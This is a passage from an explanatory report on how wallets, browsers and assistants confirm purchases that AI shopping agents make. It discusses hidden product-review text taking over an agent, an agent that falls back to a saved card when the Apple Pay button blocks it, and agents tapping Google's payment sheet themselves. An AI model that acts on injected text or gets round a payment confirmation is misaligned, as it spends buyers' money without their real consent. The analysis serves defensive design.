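It is also unclear where the amount first enters protected hardware. Apple doesn't mention the amount when it describes the authorisation that the Secure Enclave signs. Elsewhere, the target requires the phone to send payment data, including the amount and the payee, to the Secure Element over a channel protected against modification. Apple doesn't say which component puts the amount on that channel, or whether the Secure Enclave checks it first.

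If the Secure Enclave signed the amount, malware would find it harder to change the figure afterwards. The amount paid could still differ from the amount shown, because the Secure Enclave would receive the figure from software on the application processor, and Apple describes no way for it to check what is on the screen. That check requires a trusted display, which Android has offered in one form and Apple doesn't describe for the payment sheet.

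The *Certification Report* (2026) from Spain's National Cryptologic Centre (CCN) summarises the evaluation of the iPhone SE and gives some idea of how thoroughly outsiders have tested this. The laboratory repeated 31% of Apple's functional tests itself and watched Apple perform the other 69%, because many of those need internal Apple tools that modify programs or the kernel. It also devised its own attacks, and none that required only basic skill and resources succeeded. The centre adds that the certificate doesn't guarantee resistance to threats outside the target's list.

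There is reasonable evidence that an uncompromised iPhone pays the amount it shows, but almost no public evidence that an iPhone with a compromised kernel does. Few attackers can take over an iPhone's kernel, and those who can are unlikely to use that access for small purchases. In an ordinary agent checkout, a misleading label or a total the user doesn't read is a much more likely problem. The risk of a false display becomes more serious if people start to treat the sheet as proof of consent to large purchases, because the button press would look equally genuine whatever the screen had shown.

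### Four changes to the headphones order

The buyer asked for new wireless headphones under $80, and the agent reported a total of $78 from Northside Audio. Suppose one thing about the purchase then changes.

Of the changes that could be made to a purchase, Apple's system best handles a price increase that comes after the buyer has approved the payment. If the shop tries to charge $98 after the buyer has approved $78, the issuer should reject the payment, assuming that it verifies dynamic linking as Apple expects. If the price rises before the buyer presses the button, the sheet shows $98, and pressing the button approves that amount. Every cryptographic check then passes, so the buyer will catch the increase only by reading the total and remembering the limit.

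If the kernel were compromised, the screen might show $78 while the phone prepared a payment of $98. Northside's server would probably detect the mismatch if its own order were still for $78. A capable attacker would avoid the mismatch by placing a real order for $98 at some shop and hiding that shop's sheet behind a picture of the expected one. The payment would then match the order, and neither the merchant nor the issuer would see anything wrong. The buyer could not discover the substitution until the charge appeared in the bank's records.

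The payee can change in a similar way, but the cryptography protects it better. After the user approves, nobody can redirect the payment to another shop, because that shop lacks the key to decrypt it. If the agent checks out at a different shop from the one it named in the chat, the sheet should show the different shop's name, and a careful user could notice. The same user might also hesitate over a harmless difference, such as a marketplace's name in place of the seller's.

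A false label is harder to catch. If a fraudulent shop with its own valid registration used "Northside Audio" as the label for its total, the buyer would see the name they expected. The payment would still go securely to the fraudulent shop, because the encryption is tied to the merchant identifier and not the label. The sheet would give no warning, though Apple might discover the deception in a review, or the buyer might notice an unfamiliar name on the card statement.

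Suppose the price and the shop stay the same, but the cart contains a refurbished pair. Dynamic linking wouldn't detect this. A shop that bound the order with applicationData could detect a swap made after the sheet opened, but not a mistake the agent made earlier. The buyer can't catch the error on the sheet either, because a shop that follows Apple's guidance doesn't list its products there. To check the goods, the buyer has to look at the shop's order page. If the agent opened that page in a browser the buyer never sees, no person has checked them. This is the most awkward case for an agent checkout, because the buyer gave the agent the job of choosing the item.

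The last change is a subscription the buyer didn't want, such as a music service that is free for a month and then costs $9.99. Apple lets merchants declare a recurring payment as a line item, which can have a label, a cost and a frequency, and it added request types for subscriptions in iOS 16. If Northside uses these features, a careful reader will see the $9.99 even though today's total is still $78.

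If Northside leaves the subscription out of the request, the sheet looks like the sheet for a single purchase. Dynamic linking doesn't help, because today's amount and payee are both correct. The shop can't reuse the approval, so to charge the buyer again next month it would need a merchant token or card details obtained some other way. The subscription terms might be on a page that only the agent has read, and the buyer might first learn of them from a $9.99 charge.

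## What do Google Pay and Android offer in place of Apple's button?

On an Android phone, the $78 order from Northside Audio would bring up a Google Pay sheet. Like Apple's, it shows a card, an amount and a payee, but Google doesn't describe any equivalent of Apple's double press, and sometimes the buyer doesn't need to give a fingerprint. Google uses different screens for its own shopping agents. Android has a stronger form of confirmation that protects the display as well as the button, but it is optional and few apps adopted it.

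### What draws the sheet, and what it shows

On Android, the sheet comes from Google Play services, a package of Google software included on most Android devices. This package is separate from the Google Wallet app, which has a fuller interface for managing cards but isn't on every phone. Google updates Play services every three or four weeks without notifying card issuers, so an evaluation of one exact version, like ANSSI's for the iPhone, would be out of date within a month.

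On a website, a Google script opens the payment sheet. On a desktop computer, the sheet is normally a Google page in a separate browser window.

The shop's code doesn't draw the sheet in either case. But the software that does runs on the application processor, so a compromised kernel could change what the sheet shows, just as on an iPhone.

As with Apple Pay, the merchant supplies the details. The sample request in Google's merchant guide, *Strong Customer Authentication*, contains a merchant name, a total, a currency and a country, but no description of the goods. The sheet displays the merchant's name. A buyer would learn about as little about the headphones as on an iPhone.

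The total can change while the sheet is open. Mengelt and Patel (2026) announced in *The latest updates to Google Pay* that shops' Android apps can now offer delivery options on the sheet and recalculate the price, including tax, from the buyer's address. Websites could already do this. Google suggests that shops use the feature to put the Google Pay button on product pages, so buyers can skip most of the checkout. This is convenient for people, but it leaves fewer screens on which anyone could notice that an agent had picked the refurbished pair.

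Google also gives merchants a financial reason to show the right amount. According to Google's *Shift liability to issuer*, the card issuer can take over a shop's fraud losses on some payments, but not if the price is unknown or zero, or if its currency differs from that of the later charge. Google says the buyer sees this price on the sheet. The rule should reduce careless mistakes, but it doesn't cryptographically link the amount shown to the amount charged.

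### When the phone checks who is there

A person must have a screen lock to pay with Google Wallet. The phone accepts a PIN, a pattern, a password or a Class 3 biometric, the strictest of Android's three grades for fingerprint and face recognition. Google's *Verify it's you to make a purchase* excludes weaker face recognition and features such as Smart Unlock, which can keep a phone unlocked in places its owner trusts.

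According to the same page, someone who has verified themselves on the device in the past few minutes may not have to do it again to make a payment. Apple is stricter and requires a new face or passcode check for each transaction on an iPhone with Face ID.

Outside the European Economic Area, the merchant's settings can also affect whether a buyer has to unlock their device. A merchant that wants the issuer to cover fraud on Visa device tokens has to switch on an option in Google's merchant console, and Google warns that buyers may then have to unlock their device to finish paying. Without the option, some of those buyers presumably pay without unlocking it. In the EEA, where strong customer authentication already applies, the option changes nothing for the buyer.

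Suppose someone pays for a coffee with a fingerprint, and three minutes later their agent reaches the checkout for a pair of headphones. The phone may accept a tap on the payment sheet without another fingerprint. The person holding the phone is probably still its owner, so the evidence of who approved the purchase is only a little weaker than with a new check. The evidence that they meant to buy the headphones is much weaker, because the fingerprint was for the coffee and the only approval for the headphones is a tap on a screen that the operating system manages.

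When the phone does require a fingerprint, confirmation works more like Apple's Touch ID, where one gesture identifies the buyer and approves the payment. A shop that expects many agent orders has good reason to prefer this.

### A card number or a cryptogram

After the buyer approves, Google Pay sends the shop one of two kinds of credential, which look similar on the payment sheet but differ greatly as evidence.

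| | Stored card number | Device token |
|---|---|---|
| Google's name for it | PAN_ONLY | CRYPTOGRAM_3DS |
| Where the credential is | In the person's Google account | On one Android device |
| What the shop or its payment processor receives | The ordinary card number, encrypted in transit | A substitute number and a payment cryptogram |
| Bank's check when the person added the card | Not guaranteed | Yes |
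| Further check at checkout | Often needed | Usually not needed |
| Appearance on the sheet | A generic card network logo | The card's design and the bank's name |

When someone adds a card to Google Wallet on their phone, the bank verifies that they are the cardholder, and the phone stores a device token, a new number that stands in for the card number. Checkout.com's *Which Google Pay 3DS authentication methods does Flow support* explains that this ties the card to the device and that the bank then delegates authentication to Google for later payments on that device. The cryptogram is therefore good evidence that the payment came from a phone the bank has reason to associate with its customer. How well it shows that the customer was holding the phone at the time of payment depends on when the phone last verified its user.

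A stored card number is weaker evidence. It isn't tied to any device, and it may be a card that somebody once saved in Chrome. On its own, it shows little more than access to the Google account. A teenager using a parent's laptop could produce the same credential as the parent.

For this reason, *When to step-up your Google Pay transactions as a PSP* (Mengelt and Alteen, 2022) tells payment companies to ask for more evidence when a buyer chooses a stored card. The usual method is 3D Secure, in which the card issuer checks the buyer directly, for example through its own app. Google's response can also include two true-or-false values, "cardHolderAuthenticated" and "accountVerified", neither of which is about the purchase. The payment company should skip the extra check only if both are true.

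The extra check might be useful in an agent checkout. If the card issuer runs the check in its own app, it can show the amount and payee there, as dynamic linking requires. The issuer doesn't run the agent, the shop or the wallet, and has no stake in which headphones the agent chose. A stored card followed by a careful check in the issuer's app may give better evidence of consent than a device token followed by a quick tap. But shops dislike the extra step because some buyers abandon the purchase. Partly to avoid that step, Google now also lets people approve some desktop purchases on their Android phone.

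### "Buy for me"

Google's first agentic checkout grew out of price tracking. It launched in November 2025 with Wayfair, Chewy, Quince and some Shopify merchants, according to Digital Commerce 360's *Google debuts agentic checkout and AI Mode shopping features for the holidays* (2025). Vidhya Srinivasan, Google's vice president for ads and commerce, promised that Google would "always ask for your permission first".

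Suppose the person tracks the headphones with a target price of $75, and the price drops to $72. In instructions from March 2026, Google describes what happens next:

1. The person gets an email or a notification, with an estimated total that includes delivery and tax.
2. Tapping the notification opens a review page. It shows the product, the merchant, the delivery address and the Google Pay card, along with the original price, the new price and the target.
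3. The person taps "Buy for me with GPay".
4. An AI agent goes to the merchant's website, confirms that the price matches the amount the person authorised, and buys the product.

The review page's big advantage over a payment sheet is that it shows the product. The person also picked that product when they started tracking it, so the agent has less room to choose the wrong thing, though it could still get the colour or condition wrong.

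The weakness here is that the person approves before the agent goes through the checkout on its own, whereas an ordinary payment sheet asks for approval after somebody has filled in the checkout. If the shop has added a protection plan and the agent fails to deselect it, the person has already left the review page.

Google limits the damage with a rule that the agent should buy only if the final price is no higher than the total the person confirmed. Adding a $12 protection plan to the $78 order would stop the purchase. But if the shop had meanwhile cut the headphones to $60, the plan and the $6 delivery charge would bring the total back to $78, and the purchase could go through. The rule works like a small preset spending limit and, like any limit on price alone, doesn't block additions that keep the total within it.

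Google lists the price check as one of the agent's tasks. If a language model reads the price from the page, the check is only as reliable as that reading. The check is much stronger if ordinary code enforces the limit or the card credential can't pay more than $78. Google doesn't say which of these applies. Its instructions also don't mention a fingerprint, face or PIN check when the person taps the button.

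By October 2026, Google had extended the service to Australia and shortened its explanation. The new explanation keeps the price rule and the name of the button but no longer describes the review page. It also now directs anyone who receives the wrong item to the merchant instead of Google.

### Checkout inside Gemini and AI Mode

Google's newer design uses the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), an open standard for exchanges between shopping agents and merchants' servers, instead of sending an agent through the shop's website. People using Gemini, Google's assistant, or AI Mode in Google Search can buy from participating merchants without leaving Google. Google says the feature covers eligible products in the United States, Canada and Australia. In May, Google's *How we’re helping retailers thrive with new Universal Commerce Protocol features* (2026) announced a Universal Cart, which holds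 items from several retailers and lets people pay with Google Pay "in just a few taps".

In Google's *Native checkout*, a guide for merchants' programmers, the agent can help the person add items to the cart. Once the person decides to check out, the agent hands over to a "Google UI", where the person fills in the delivery and payment details and places the order. Google writes that "the Agent is not involved in this part, ensuring determinism", meaning that ordinary code runs the checkout and the same order should always produce the same page.

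This division is sensible because a language model that has misinterpreted the request, or followed instructions hidden in a product review, can still fill the cart incorrectly, but it doesn't write the description of the cart that the user sees when approving the purchase.

The purchase details also come from fairly reliable sources. Google identifies each product by a number that must match the merchant's product feed, the catalogue the merchant sends to Google. The merchant's server then returns the title, quantity and price of each item, and recalculates tax and delivery when the address changes. If the agent picked refurbished headphones, the product title should show that they are refurbished, assuming the merchant labelled them honestly and the page displays the full title.

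The merchant's server can also stop an order by replying that the buyer needs to review it and supplying a link to the merchant's own page. Google's example is a shop that wants additional verification for orders over $500. A shop could also use this reply when an order looks like an agent's mistake, such as six identical pairs of headphones.

However, UCP checkout provides weaker evidence of who approved a purchase than an ordinary Google Pay purchase with a device token. It currently uses card numbers stored in Google Wallet. Google's sample configuration for merchants allows only these card numbers, and Checkout.com's *Accept a payment via Google AI* says that its integration supports nothing else. PayPal, which documents the same system for its payment service Braintree, adds that Google prepares the payment token on its servers, whereas an ordinary Google Pay integration does this in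 the buyer's app or browser.

The payment doesn't include a device cryptogram to show that it came from the buyer's phone. Instead, the merchant gets a token from Google and some risk signals about the buyer. Clicking "Place Order" completes the purchase, and Google's guide for merchants doesn't mention a fingerprint check at that point. Google may well check the buyer in other ways, and the merchant's payment company can still ask for 3D Secure. Google has written that more forms of payment may follow, so this could change.

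### When Google draws the page and runs the agent

The "Buy for me" review page and the UCP checkout are both Google pages. Neither is a panel drawn by the operating system, and Google doesn't describe either as using protected hardware.

This matters less than it might seem for an agent's ordinary failures, provided that code, rather than the model, fills the page from the merchant's data. The UCP page may even guard against them better than Apple's system-drawn sheet, since it can name the goods.

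Google's own confirmation screen is a weaker check when the problem is on Google's side. In the headphones purchase, Google might suggest the product, run the agent, display the total, store the card and make the phone's operating system. A bug that attached the wrong product to a listing could affect both the agent's recommendation and the page where the buyer is supposed to catch the agent's mistakes. Google also earns money from shopping ads, so it has a stake in what people buy. Even if Google never falsifies a checkout, a second company's screen would be a more independent check.

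The merchant provides some of that independence, because its server holds the order and calculates the total. The merchant can check that it charges for the order it received, but it can't see what Google showed the buyer. In a dispute about what was on the screen, Google probably has the best records.

A signed record of the screen would help settle that. Android has had a way to make one since 2018.

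### A screen the kernel can't change

Android Protected Confirmation shows a person a short message on a screen that the main operating system doesn't control, and produces a signed statement that the person accepted it. Google introduced it in Android 9, first on the Pixel 3. *Android Protected Confirmation* (Danisevskis, 2018) describes it as the first feature of its kind on a major mobile system. Google's partners planned to use it for money transfers at the Royal Bank of Canada and to control insulin pumps, where a false number on the screen could injure someone.

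Android Protected Confirmation relies on the trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated part of the main processor with its own small operating system. Unlike Apple's Secure Enclave, the TEE shares a processor with Android, but the hardware prevents Android from reading the TEE's memory. The Android Open Source Project's *Protected Confirmation* describes two components inside the TEE, one that displays the message and registers the person's answer and another that protects the signing key.

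Suppose a bank wants to use this for the headphones. Google's *Android Protected Confirmation*, the guide for developers, describes roughly this sequence:

1. The bank's app creates a signing key that works only for messages a person has confirmed. It sends the bank the public half of the key, with a certificate from the phone's hardware that vouches for the restriction.
2. When a payment is due, the bank's server supplies a one-time number.
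3. The app passes the number and a message, such as "Pay Northside Audio $78?", to the TEE, which takes over the screen and displays the message.
4. The person reads it and accepts or declines.
5. If the person accepts, the TEE packages the message with the one-time number, and the phone signs the package.
6. The bank's server checks the signature, the certificate, the number and the message, and only then makes the payment.

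Malware on the phone can't skip the check in step 6, because the check runs on a remote server. The one-time number prevents anyone from reusing an old approval.

The check on the message is easy to get wrong because the phone also signs data that the person never sees. An app can attach this extra data, such as an order number, to the request. Malware could leave "Pay Northside Audio $78?" on the screen and attach the number of a different order, and the signature would still be valid. Google therefore warns that the receiving server should treat only the displayed text as confirmed. Google's *ConfirmationPrompt*, the technical reference, recommends that the server generate the expected text itself and compare it with the displayed text.

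The message for an agent checkout therefore has to include the goods. "Pay Northside Audio $78 for one pair of new wireless headphones?" would cover all the important facts, and the merchant's server could check it against the order. A hash of the cart in the extra data, like the hash in Apple's applicationData field, would not show the person what they were buying.

#### The rules for phone makers

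The Android Open Source Project's *Protected confirmation implementation* sets out what a phone must do even if an attacker already controls the kernel. A manufacturer that can't meet these requirements can't offer Protected Confirmation.

Like Apple's double press, the wiring rule is meant to stop malware from faking the user's confirmation. No component that the kernel can control may be able to drive a wire connected to the confirmation button, because malware could use that component to fake a press. The project gives the main chip and the power management chip as examples.

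Manufacturers may also use buttons drawn on the touchscreen, but the TEE then has to take over the touch controller and clear its state first, so that an earlier touch can't count as an answer.

The rules for the display go further than anything Apple describes for its payment sheet. Every component involved must run trusted firmware, the low-level software built into a piece of hardware. The project singles out the driver for the display panel, because a malicious one could prevent the person from seeing the message. Other rules cover more ordinary ways to mislead someone:

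- The dialog must ignore all input for at least one second after it appears, so that a person who was tapping something else doesn't accept it by accident.
- No notification may cover it, and an incoming call cancels it.
- The screen can't rotate, because a compromised system could use rotation to put a button in a misleading place.
- The whole message must fit on the screen, or the phone must cancel the transaction.
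- Screen-sharing software may not show the dialog or answer it.

The one-second delay would be useful on any payment sheet that an agent can open without warning. It would also have helped against the scam apps that caught people with a finger on the home button. The rule about message length would be a nuisance for shopping. A sentence can describe one pair of headphones, but a week's groceries wouldn't fit on one screen, and a summary such as "43 items" would leave the person with the same problem as a payment sheet does.

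The dialog may also be unavailable while an accessibility service such as a screen reader is running, so an app that required the dialog would exclude some users.

#### What the signature proves

Danisevskis overstated the protection in writing that neither malware nor a compromised operating system could "fool the user into authorizing anything". The design should prevent malware from showing one message and signing another. It can't prevent malware from showing an unwanted message, which the person might accept because people accept a lot of dialogs without reading them. It also can't ensure that the message is true. If an agent's own app wrote "new wireless headphones" for a cart that held a refurbished pair, the person would confirm a false description on a trustworthy screen. Only a server with a record of the real order could catch this.

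Within those limits, it gives better assurance that the user saw the correct details than anything Apple has documented. A bank would know which words were on the screen even if an attacker had taken over the rest of the phone. Google's documentation of the Google Pay sheet doesn't mention it, so a Google Pay approval shouldn't be assumed to include this protection.

### Why so few apps use it

A few years after Android Protected Confirmation launched, an Android engineer named Johnson moved to retire it. Johnson gave two reasons in *Deprecate uses of Android Protected Confirmation*, a note attached to a change in Android's source code.

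The first was that each manufacturer had to write and maintain a substantial amount of device-specific interface code inside the TEE, so they could not all share one version. This follows fairly directly from the rules above, since a trusted screen needs its own software to draw text and handle the display, and that software differs from phone to phone.

The second reason was that app developers hadn't adopted it. Android offered them easier ways to check a user's intent, which Johnson described as "less secure than Trusted UI" but more widespread. The two reasons probably reinforced each other, since banks gain little from building a confirmation that most of their customers' phones can't show, and manufacturers have little reason to support a feature that no bank uses.

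A later change reversed this one. The only explanation in *Revert "Deprecate uses of Android Protected Confirmation"*, preserved by OmniROM, a project that maintains its own version of Android, is that the revert would "fix inadvertent partial deprecation". Nothing in it contradicts Johnson's reasons. The removed warning had attributed the deprecation to low adoption among manufacturers and developers, and to a lack of devices that supported the feature. The revert is therefore evidence about the feature's official status, but hardly any evidence that more people were using it.

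Officially, the feature is still available. Google's technical reference, updated in February 2026, doesn't mark it as deprecated, and in December 2026 the developer guide still explained how to use it. Google's *2026 Android Security Paper* (2026) recommends it for bank payments and insulin injections, and calls it "an optional feature for Android devices". Google doesn't say how many current phones support it. An app has to check each phone for support, and a shop or bank that wanted to rely on the feature for agent purchases would need another method for customers whose phones lack it.

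### Keys that need a fingerprint

That other method would probably be an authentication-bound key. Android's Keystore, the system that protects apps' cryptographic keys, can hold a key that works only after the phone authenticates its user. The app's developer can choose to keep the key usable for a set number of seconds afterward.

A bank's app could use such a key to sign "Northside Audio, $78" after the person gives a fingerprint. The key never leaves the protected hardware, so an ordinary app, including an agent's, can't copy it. Nor can the app use the key without the person's fingerprint or screen lock, and the phone can give the bank a certificate proving that the key requires authentication.

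Unlike Protected Confirmation, an authentication-bound key doesn't prove what the person saw. The bank's app draws the confirmation on the ordinary screen and then asks the Keystore to sign some data, which the Keystore can't check against the screen. A compromised operating system could display $78, wait for the fingerprint and have the key sign $98. The bank would receive a valid signature from a genuine phone, along with a genuine certificate. The certificate includes the version and security state of the phone's software, but only as they were when the app created the key, which may have been months earlier.

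If the developer lets a key stay usable for 30 seconds after a fingerprint check, the app can also sign a second payment in that time without a second fingerprint. Requiring a new check for every signature prevents this, and for agent purchases it seems well worth the small inconvenience.

In the deprecation notice, Android's developers described these keys as only "a partial replacement" for Protected Confirmation. The keys provide decent evidence of who approved a transaction, and on an uncompromised phone, the app will normally sign what it displayed. That is tolerable for buying headphones, but less so for a large bank transfer.

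### A dialog drawn by the browser

Many agent purchases will happen in a browser, where a shop's page can't directly use either kind of Android key. W3C's *Secure Payment Confirmation* (2026), a draft web standard, describes a way to confirm payments in a browser. The browser shows a dialog with the payment details, checks the person's fingerprint, face or device passcode, and produces a signed record for the bank.

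The person first registers with their bank, which stores a public key. At checkout, the bank sends the shop a random challenge, and the shop's page asks the browser to open the dialog, which shows the payee, the total and the card. If the person agrees and passes the check, the browser returns a signature over those details, and the shop forwards it to the bank. W3C requires that a malicious website be unable to bypass the dialog, so a page can't get a signature for $98 by drawing its own panel that shows $78.

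The payee's name still comes from the shop's page, as it does on Apple's sheet. But the data to be signed also includes the web address of the page the person was visiting, which the browser supplies. If a fraudulent shop called itself "Northside Audio", the bank could compare this address with the business requesting the money. The address is more useful than the name alone, but only if the bank makes that comparison.

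The draft also provides for a second key that stays on one device, so its signature can show which device the person was using. A passkey's signature can't prove this, because passkeys, the login credentials many people now use, can be copied to all of a person's phones and computers. A browser may keep the second key in secure hardware.

The dialog shares two limits with the payment sheets. A compromised computer could alter what the dialog displays, and the details to be signed don't include the goods.

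Two details of the draft matter more when an agent is using the browser. First, a browser may let a page open the dialog without a recent click. This helps people returning from their bank's website, but it also means a prompt can appear unexpectedly. Second, the draft includes a test mode in which the browser skips the dialog and behaves as though the person had read and accepted it. Browsers should allow this mode only under automated testing, and checking the person's identity is a separate step, but a company that builds a browser agent on testing tools would need to make sure the mode was off.

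The specification was still a draft in July 2026. Chrome has an implementation, but W3C can't advance the specification until two independent browser implementations are shown to work together.

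## Can an AI agent bring up a payment sheet, and can it approve the payment itself?

An AI agent that operates a shop's page can usually bring up a payment sheet by clicking the Apple Pay or Google Pay button. Approving the payment is harder. On a Face ID iPhone in its standard setting, Apple Pay requires a press of the side button, which software can't fake. Google Pay sometimes requires only a tap on the screen, which an agent that controls the screen might be able to make.

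How close an agent gets to approving a payment also depends on where it runs.

| Where the agent runs | Can it open a sheet? | Can it see or operate the sheet? | Where the person acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the phone's own assistant | Yes, if it can operate the shop's app or page | Perhaps, but it can't press Apple's button | On the same phone |
| In a browser on the person's computer | Yes, by clicking the payment button | Usually not Apple's sheet; possibly Google's, which is a web page | At the computer, or on a phone |
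| In a remote cloud browser | Only as far as a code to scan or a Google page | It sees the code or the Google page, but not the phone | On the phone |

### An assistant on the phone

In June 2026, Apple introduced Siri AI, a rebuilt version of its assistant that can act across apps. The only payment example in the announcement is splitting a bill with friends through Apple Cash, which works only in the United States (Apple, 2026). The announcement doesn't explain how Siri AI would confirm a purchase from a shop.

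If Siri AI brought up the payment sheet for the headphones order, the person would presumably still have to double-press the side button and pass a face or passcode check. The access rule in Apple's security target has no exception for an assistant, although the evaluators examined software older than iOS 27. The side button can also start a conversation with Siri, so a person might use it both to start a purchase and to approve it. The gestures differ, so someone is unlikely to pay by accident while calling the assistant.

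A bigger concern is what the assistant says while the sheet is open. Siri AI can answer questions about the screen, and a buyer who sees only "$78" and a shop's name might ask whether these are the right headphones. If Siri AI chose them, it would be vouching for its own choice. Its answer could undo the benefit of an independent sheet, much as the agent's explanation did in Kodathala and colleagues' test.

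On an iPhone, assistants from companies other than Apple are ordinary apps, and iOS doesn't let one app operate another. They can still send the person to a shop's page, where the person can open the payment sheet.

Since version 137 of Chrome, shops' pages embedded in an Android app can open the phone's own Google Pay sheet and use its device tokens if the app's developer enables this, according to Ugia (2025), in *New Google Pay features to enhance your payment flows*. An AI assistant could therefore also show a shop's checkout inside its own app and finish with a sheet that Google draws.

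Google's assistant, Gemini, can also operate some other Android apps. This could weaken the Google Pay sheet as a confirmation step. If the person has just unlocked the phone to give Gemini the task, Google Pay may not verify their identity again, and a tap might be enough to complete the payment. If the agent made that tap, it would not be evidence that the person wanted the headphones. Google could prevent this by blocking automated taps on the sheet or by requiring a fingerprint for every purchase an agent starts.

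### A browser on the person's computer

In Safari on a Mac, an agent can fill in the shop's checkout and click the Apple Pay button, and macOS then opens the payment sheet outside the page. An agent that controls only the page can't go any further. An agent with permission to take screenshots and move the mouse across the whole desktop might see the sheet and perhaps click on parts of it, but it can't touch the fingerprint sensor, or double-press the Touch ID button if the person pays with a password.

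Google's sheet is more exposed on a computer, where it is normally a web page. An agent that can operate all the browser's windows could in principle read that page and click its buttons. If the payment uses a stored card number and the card issuer doesn't require a further check, the purchase might go through without the person touching anything.

Whether the agent can approve the payment itself depends on how the browser's maker has limited it. The maker could sensibly block the agent from payment windows altogether, but a bug or an update could change that rule because it is only in software. Apple's hardware button doesn't depend on the agent's software working correctly.

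An agent may be able to avoid both sheets by paying another way. If the person has saved a card with the shop, the agent may only need to click "Place order", and no wallet appears. An agent that stops at an Apple Pay sheet because it can't press the button might then try the saved card to finish the task. The double press protects only payments made with Apple Pay, so a person who wants to rely on the sheet needs an agent that has no access to saved cards, or a shop that refuses them for agent checkouts.

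### A browser in the cloud

Some agents use a browser on a server owned by the company running the agent. That server doesn't have the person's wallet or fingerprint sensor. The agent can fill the cart and choose a payment method, but if the payment comes from the person's phone, they have to approve it there.

Text in a product review might take over the agent, but this separation would keep it from also controlling the phone. The person would see the sheet on a device that the agent had never operated. However, if the person has signed a remote agent in to a shop, the agent can use a card saved there, just as a local agent can.

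The separation also makes it harder for the person to know what they are approving. Someone at their own computer can look at the shop's page before picking up the phone, but someone using a remote browser sees the page only if the agent's service shows it to them. A live picture of the browser lets them check that the cart holds new headphones, while a written summary has the same problem as confirming in a chat.

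### Moving the approval to a phone

Apple Pay's handoff begins with a code on the screen. According to Apple, a shop that adds Apple's software kit to its site can offer Apple Pay in other browsers on Macs, PCs and other devices. For the headphones, it would work roughly like this:

1. The agent clicks the Apple Pay button in a browser other than Safari.
2. The page displays a code.
3. The person scans the code with their iPhone, which opens the payment sheet.
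4. The person checks the sheet and approves the payment on the phone.

The agent can do the first step alone, but the person has to see the code to scan it. That is easy if the agent's browser is running on their own computer. If the browser is remote, the agent's service has to send them an image of the code. If they are following the agent on the iPhone they would scan with, they would need a second screen, because the phone's camera can't scan its own screen.

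Google announced its version, Cross-device Payment Verification, in May 2026. For what Google calls qualifying transactions, a desktop shopper gets a notification on a trusted Android phone or scans a code, then approves the payment by unlocking the phone with a face, fingerprint or PIN. The payment uses a device token, which gives the bank better evidence than a stored card number.

PhoneArena's *Google Pay is about to make desktop checkout way less of a chore* noted after the announcement that Google gave no launch date. Google also doesn't specify which transactions qualify, so a shop can't assume that every purchase by an agent will reach the phone.

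For a remote agent, the notification is more convenient than a code because nobody has to see the agent's screen. But Google has to know whose phone to notify, so the remote browser would presumably need to be signed in to the person's Google account. That would give the agent a lot of access just to request approval for a $78 purchase.

Google compares the experience to unlocking a phone and reports that buyers in its research perceived it as highly secure. That is weak evidence that they would notice a wrong purchase. People unlock their phones dozens of times a day without reading anything first, and a payment approval that feels the same encourages them to approve without reading. Google presents the feature as a way to meet European authentication rules, but its description leaves out what the phone displays.

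#### Whose purchase is it?

If a payment request for $78 appears on the person's phone when the agent is about to buy the headphones, it might come from a different purchase. A fraudster could start their own order and show the person its code, perhaps on a page the agent has opened. If the person scans the code, the phone will show a genuine sheet for the fraudster's order, and the face check and button press will also be genuine.

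The first things to compare are the shop's name and the exact total. Checking them will catch a careless fraud, but not someone who orders the same headphones from the same shop to a different address. The delivery address would reveal that, but shops often collect it earlier in the checkout, and the sheet may then not show it.

Timing is little help in telling a false request from a real one, because a false request is most likely to succeed when the person is expecting a real one. Receiving two requests at once should be a reason to decline both and check the order.

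Google's *Origin trial* describes a stronger safeguard for presenting an identity document from an Android phone to desktop Chrome. The person scans a code in Chrome, and the two devices use Bluetooth to check that they are close together, so a code copied from a distant computer shouldn't work. Neither company mentions such a check when describing its payment handoff. Adding one would protect people who shop at their own desks, but it would also block every remote agent, including honest ones, because their browsers run in data centres far from the user's phone.

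For remote agents, the phone could instead show an order number and a description of the goods, both supplied by the merchant. The person could compare them with the order on the merchant's own page. Comparing them with the agent's chat would be a much weaker check, since a manipulated agent could repeat the fraudster's order number.

Apple already does something similar in physical shops. According to Apple, a customer using its Tap to Share feature taps their phone against the merchant's iPhone, views an itemised cart and can then pay with Apple Pay. The tap links the cart to the shop the customer is in. An equivalent for online orders would need another way to link the cart to the seller, but it would fill the largest gap in the payment sheet.

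### Where assistants stop

Most companies that offer shopping agents have added their own confirmation step. When Google introduced app automation for Gemini in early 2026, the assistant could prepare an order in food delivery and ride apps, but the user had to review and submit it. These apps often charge a card the user saved earlier, so the final tap may not open a Google Pay sheet.

The main laboratories' browser agents started with similar rules:

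- OpenAI's Operator, which ran in a remote browser when it launched in January 2025, asked for confirmation before it placed an order. It also gave the person control of the browser to enter payment details.
- Anthropic's Claude extension for Chrome, which began as a test in August 2025, asked before high-risk actions, including purchases.
- Google's auto browse feature, which lets Gemini operate Chrome on the person's computer, launched in January 2026 with a pause for confirmation before purchases.

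When Operator handed control to the user for payment, the card details were kept from the model, and the user looked at the shop's real checkout page before paying. A question in a side panel is quicker to answer but shows the user less.

These rules guard against ordinary mistakes only if the agent recognises when it is about to buy something. A button labelled "Continue" might place an order, and an agent that misreads it won't stop to ask. A payment sheet works even if the agent doesn't notice, because the shop can't collect an Apple Pay payment until the person has approved it on the sheet. Using both is probably best, because the agent's question can describe the goods and the wallet's sheet independently shows the price and payee.

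### The dispute over outside assistants in the EU

Apple can decide how Siri AI handles a purchase because it makes both the assistant and the phone. In the European Union, it may have to give rival assistants the same abilities. The Digital Markets Act (DMA), the EU's competition law for the largest online platforms, requires Apple to let other companies use the iPhone features that its own services use. Apple and the European Commission, which enforces the law, disagree about how to provide that access safely for an assistant that can act across apps.

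On 8 June 2026, Apple announced that Siri AI would not launch on iPhones and iPads in the EU with iOS 27, though it would be available there on Macs and the Vision Pro. Apple claims in *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU* (2026) that regulators want any AI system to have nearly unlimited access to a user's device. It says such a system could, among other things, make purchases without the user's "ongoing visibility and control". Apple also cites research in which attackers hijacked AI systems to steal data and change files.

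Apple proposed the Trusted System Agent, an intermediary between outside assistants and the phone. Bloomberg's *Apple Delays Siri AI in EU, Says Regulators Won't Engage* (2026) reports that it would give those assistants the same features as Siri AI while limiting the data they could reach. Apple wanted to launch Siri AI in the EU and then phase in the intermediary over 18 months. According to Apple, the Commission rejected this and every other proposal the company made.

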